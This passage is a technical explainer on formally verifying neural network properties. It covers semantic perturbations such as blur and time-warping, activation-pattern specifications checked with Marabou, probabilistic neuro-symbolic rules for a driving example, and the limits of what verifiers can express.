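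Time-warping, which speeds up some parts of a recording and slows down others, is harder. It needs ReLUs to compute how much each position contributes to every other, which takes 48 million neurons in the largest cases. Here the method settled 49% of 1,944 queries. The paper's illustration also contains a mistake. At full strength, the text gives (1.2, 0.7, 3.4, 2.8) as the output for (1, 2, 3, 4), but the printed network computes (1.2, 1.3, 3.4, 3.2).

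Using a single z narrows what a proof covers. For blur, the proof covers only the images on a straight line between the original and the fully blurred version, so a different kind of blur needs another query. The idea is older than the paper suggests. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) notes that its verifier can handle filtered images if they form a finite union of polytopes. *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against Semantic Perturbations* (2019) presents a general toolkit for changes that alter an image's pixels too much for an ordinary ε-ball.

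### Conditions on hidden neurons

Images of the same digit tend to activate many of the same neurons, even when their pixels differ a lot. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le et al., 2022) uses this to define regions much larger than an ε-ball. For each digit, the pattern lists the neurons that are active for at least a share δ of its training images, and those that are inactive for at least that share. An input follows the pattern if every listed neuron is in its listed state.

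A pattern makes the query easier for Marabou because it fixes the state of each listed ReLU. A linear constraint replaces the ReLU, and the solver doesn't have to try both of its states. With δ = 99%, Marabou proved that one network classifies every possible input that follows the pattern for "1" as a "1". That pattern covers 959 of the 1,135 test images of a 1 (84%) and no test images of other digits.

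Choosing δ involves a trade-off. At δ = 100%, the pattern lists fewer neurons and covers 1,124 of the test images, but the region contains counterexamples. At δ = 90%, it lists more neurons and covers only 126. The 84% in the paper's abstract is the figure for the digit 1, although the abstract doesn't specify this. At δ = 99%, the patterns for the other digits cover 71% to 82% of their test images.

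The pattern comes from the network itself, so the proof shows only that the network is consistent, which doesn't make its answers correct. If a sloppily written 7 follows the pattern for "1", the proof guarantees that the network will misread it. An engineer who prefers to add layers can use skip connections to carry the hidden values to the network's output and write atoms over them.

### Probabilities of statements

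Some systems pass the confidences of several networks to a set of logical rules. In an example from Manginas, Manginas and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification*, one network detects red lights and cars ahead, while another chooses between braking and accelerating. The rule is that the car must brake if the light is red or a car is in front. If braking and accelerating are the only two options, the probability of obeying the rule is

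p(brake) + p(accelerate) · (1 − p(red light)) · (1 − p(car in front)).

For probabilities of 0.7, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8, this gives 0.724. Treating "brake" and "accelerate" as independent events, as in the paper's general definition, gives 0.497. In the paper, an input is robust if the probability stays above 0.5 throughout the ε-ball, so the independence assumption alone can change the result.

Manginas and colleagues combine the networks and the formula in one ONNX file. The formula uses only addition, subtraction and multiplication, but the multiplications make it not piecewise linear. Once each confidence has a known range, the formula's minimum and maximum can be found by setting every confidence to one end of its range, but n confidences give 2ⁿ combinations to check. The group therefore uses bound propagation, which leaves some queries undecided.

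### What stays out of reach, and what is only expensive

With three or more classes, a finite ReLU network cannot express a softmax threshold exactly, because the boundary is curved. It can approximate the threshold as closely as needed, but closer approximations require more ReLUs.

To improve on the lead test, the engineer can merge the rivals two at a time. Two rivals with logits a and b together count as much as one rival with the logit

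max(a, b) + ln(1 + exp(−|a − b|)).

The second term is a curve in one variable, and about six straight segments approximate it to within 0.01. Nine rivals can be merged in four rounds, each adding at most 0.01 of error, so the final lead is off by at most 0.04, compared with an uncertainty of 2.197 for the simple lead test with ten classes. Loose bounds on the extra ReLUs may cancel some of this gain in precision.

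An engineer can write queries that cover a whole input space, add copies of the network, or use finer approximations. The only obstacle is the verifier's running time.

A verifier's yes-or-no answer does not give the fraction of the ε-ball that violates a condition, and combining any fixed number of copies of the network does not change this. Random sampling can estimate that fraction, with a statistical guarantee instead of a proof.

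One output vector also cannot settle a condition that alternates between "for every" and "there is". An engineer might require that for every dark photograph of a sign, there is a brightness correction z at which the classifier reads the sign correctly. A violation is a photograph for which every z fails. The verifier can search for a photograph and a z together, but to find a violation it would need a separate proof for each photograph it considers that every z fails.

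In principle, a finite piecewise-linear component could replace the search for z if the network uses only ReLUs and the correction adds z to every pixel, because standard methods can eliminate "there is a z" from a formula made of linear inequalities. But the resulting formula depends on all the network's weights and can be extremely long.

Two restricted versions are practical. If the camera offers only ten corrections, ten copies of the network joined with "or" express the condition exactly. Otherwise, the engineer can add a component that computes z from the photograph. A proof with this component also proves the original condition, since the component supplies a suitable z every time. A counterexample shows only that the component's choice of z fails, and another z might still work.
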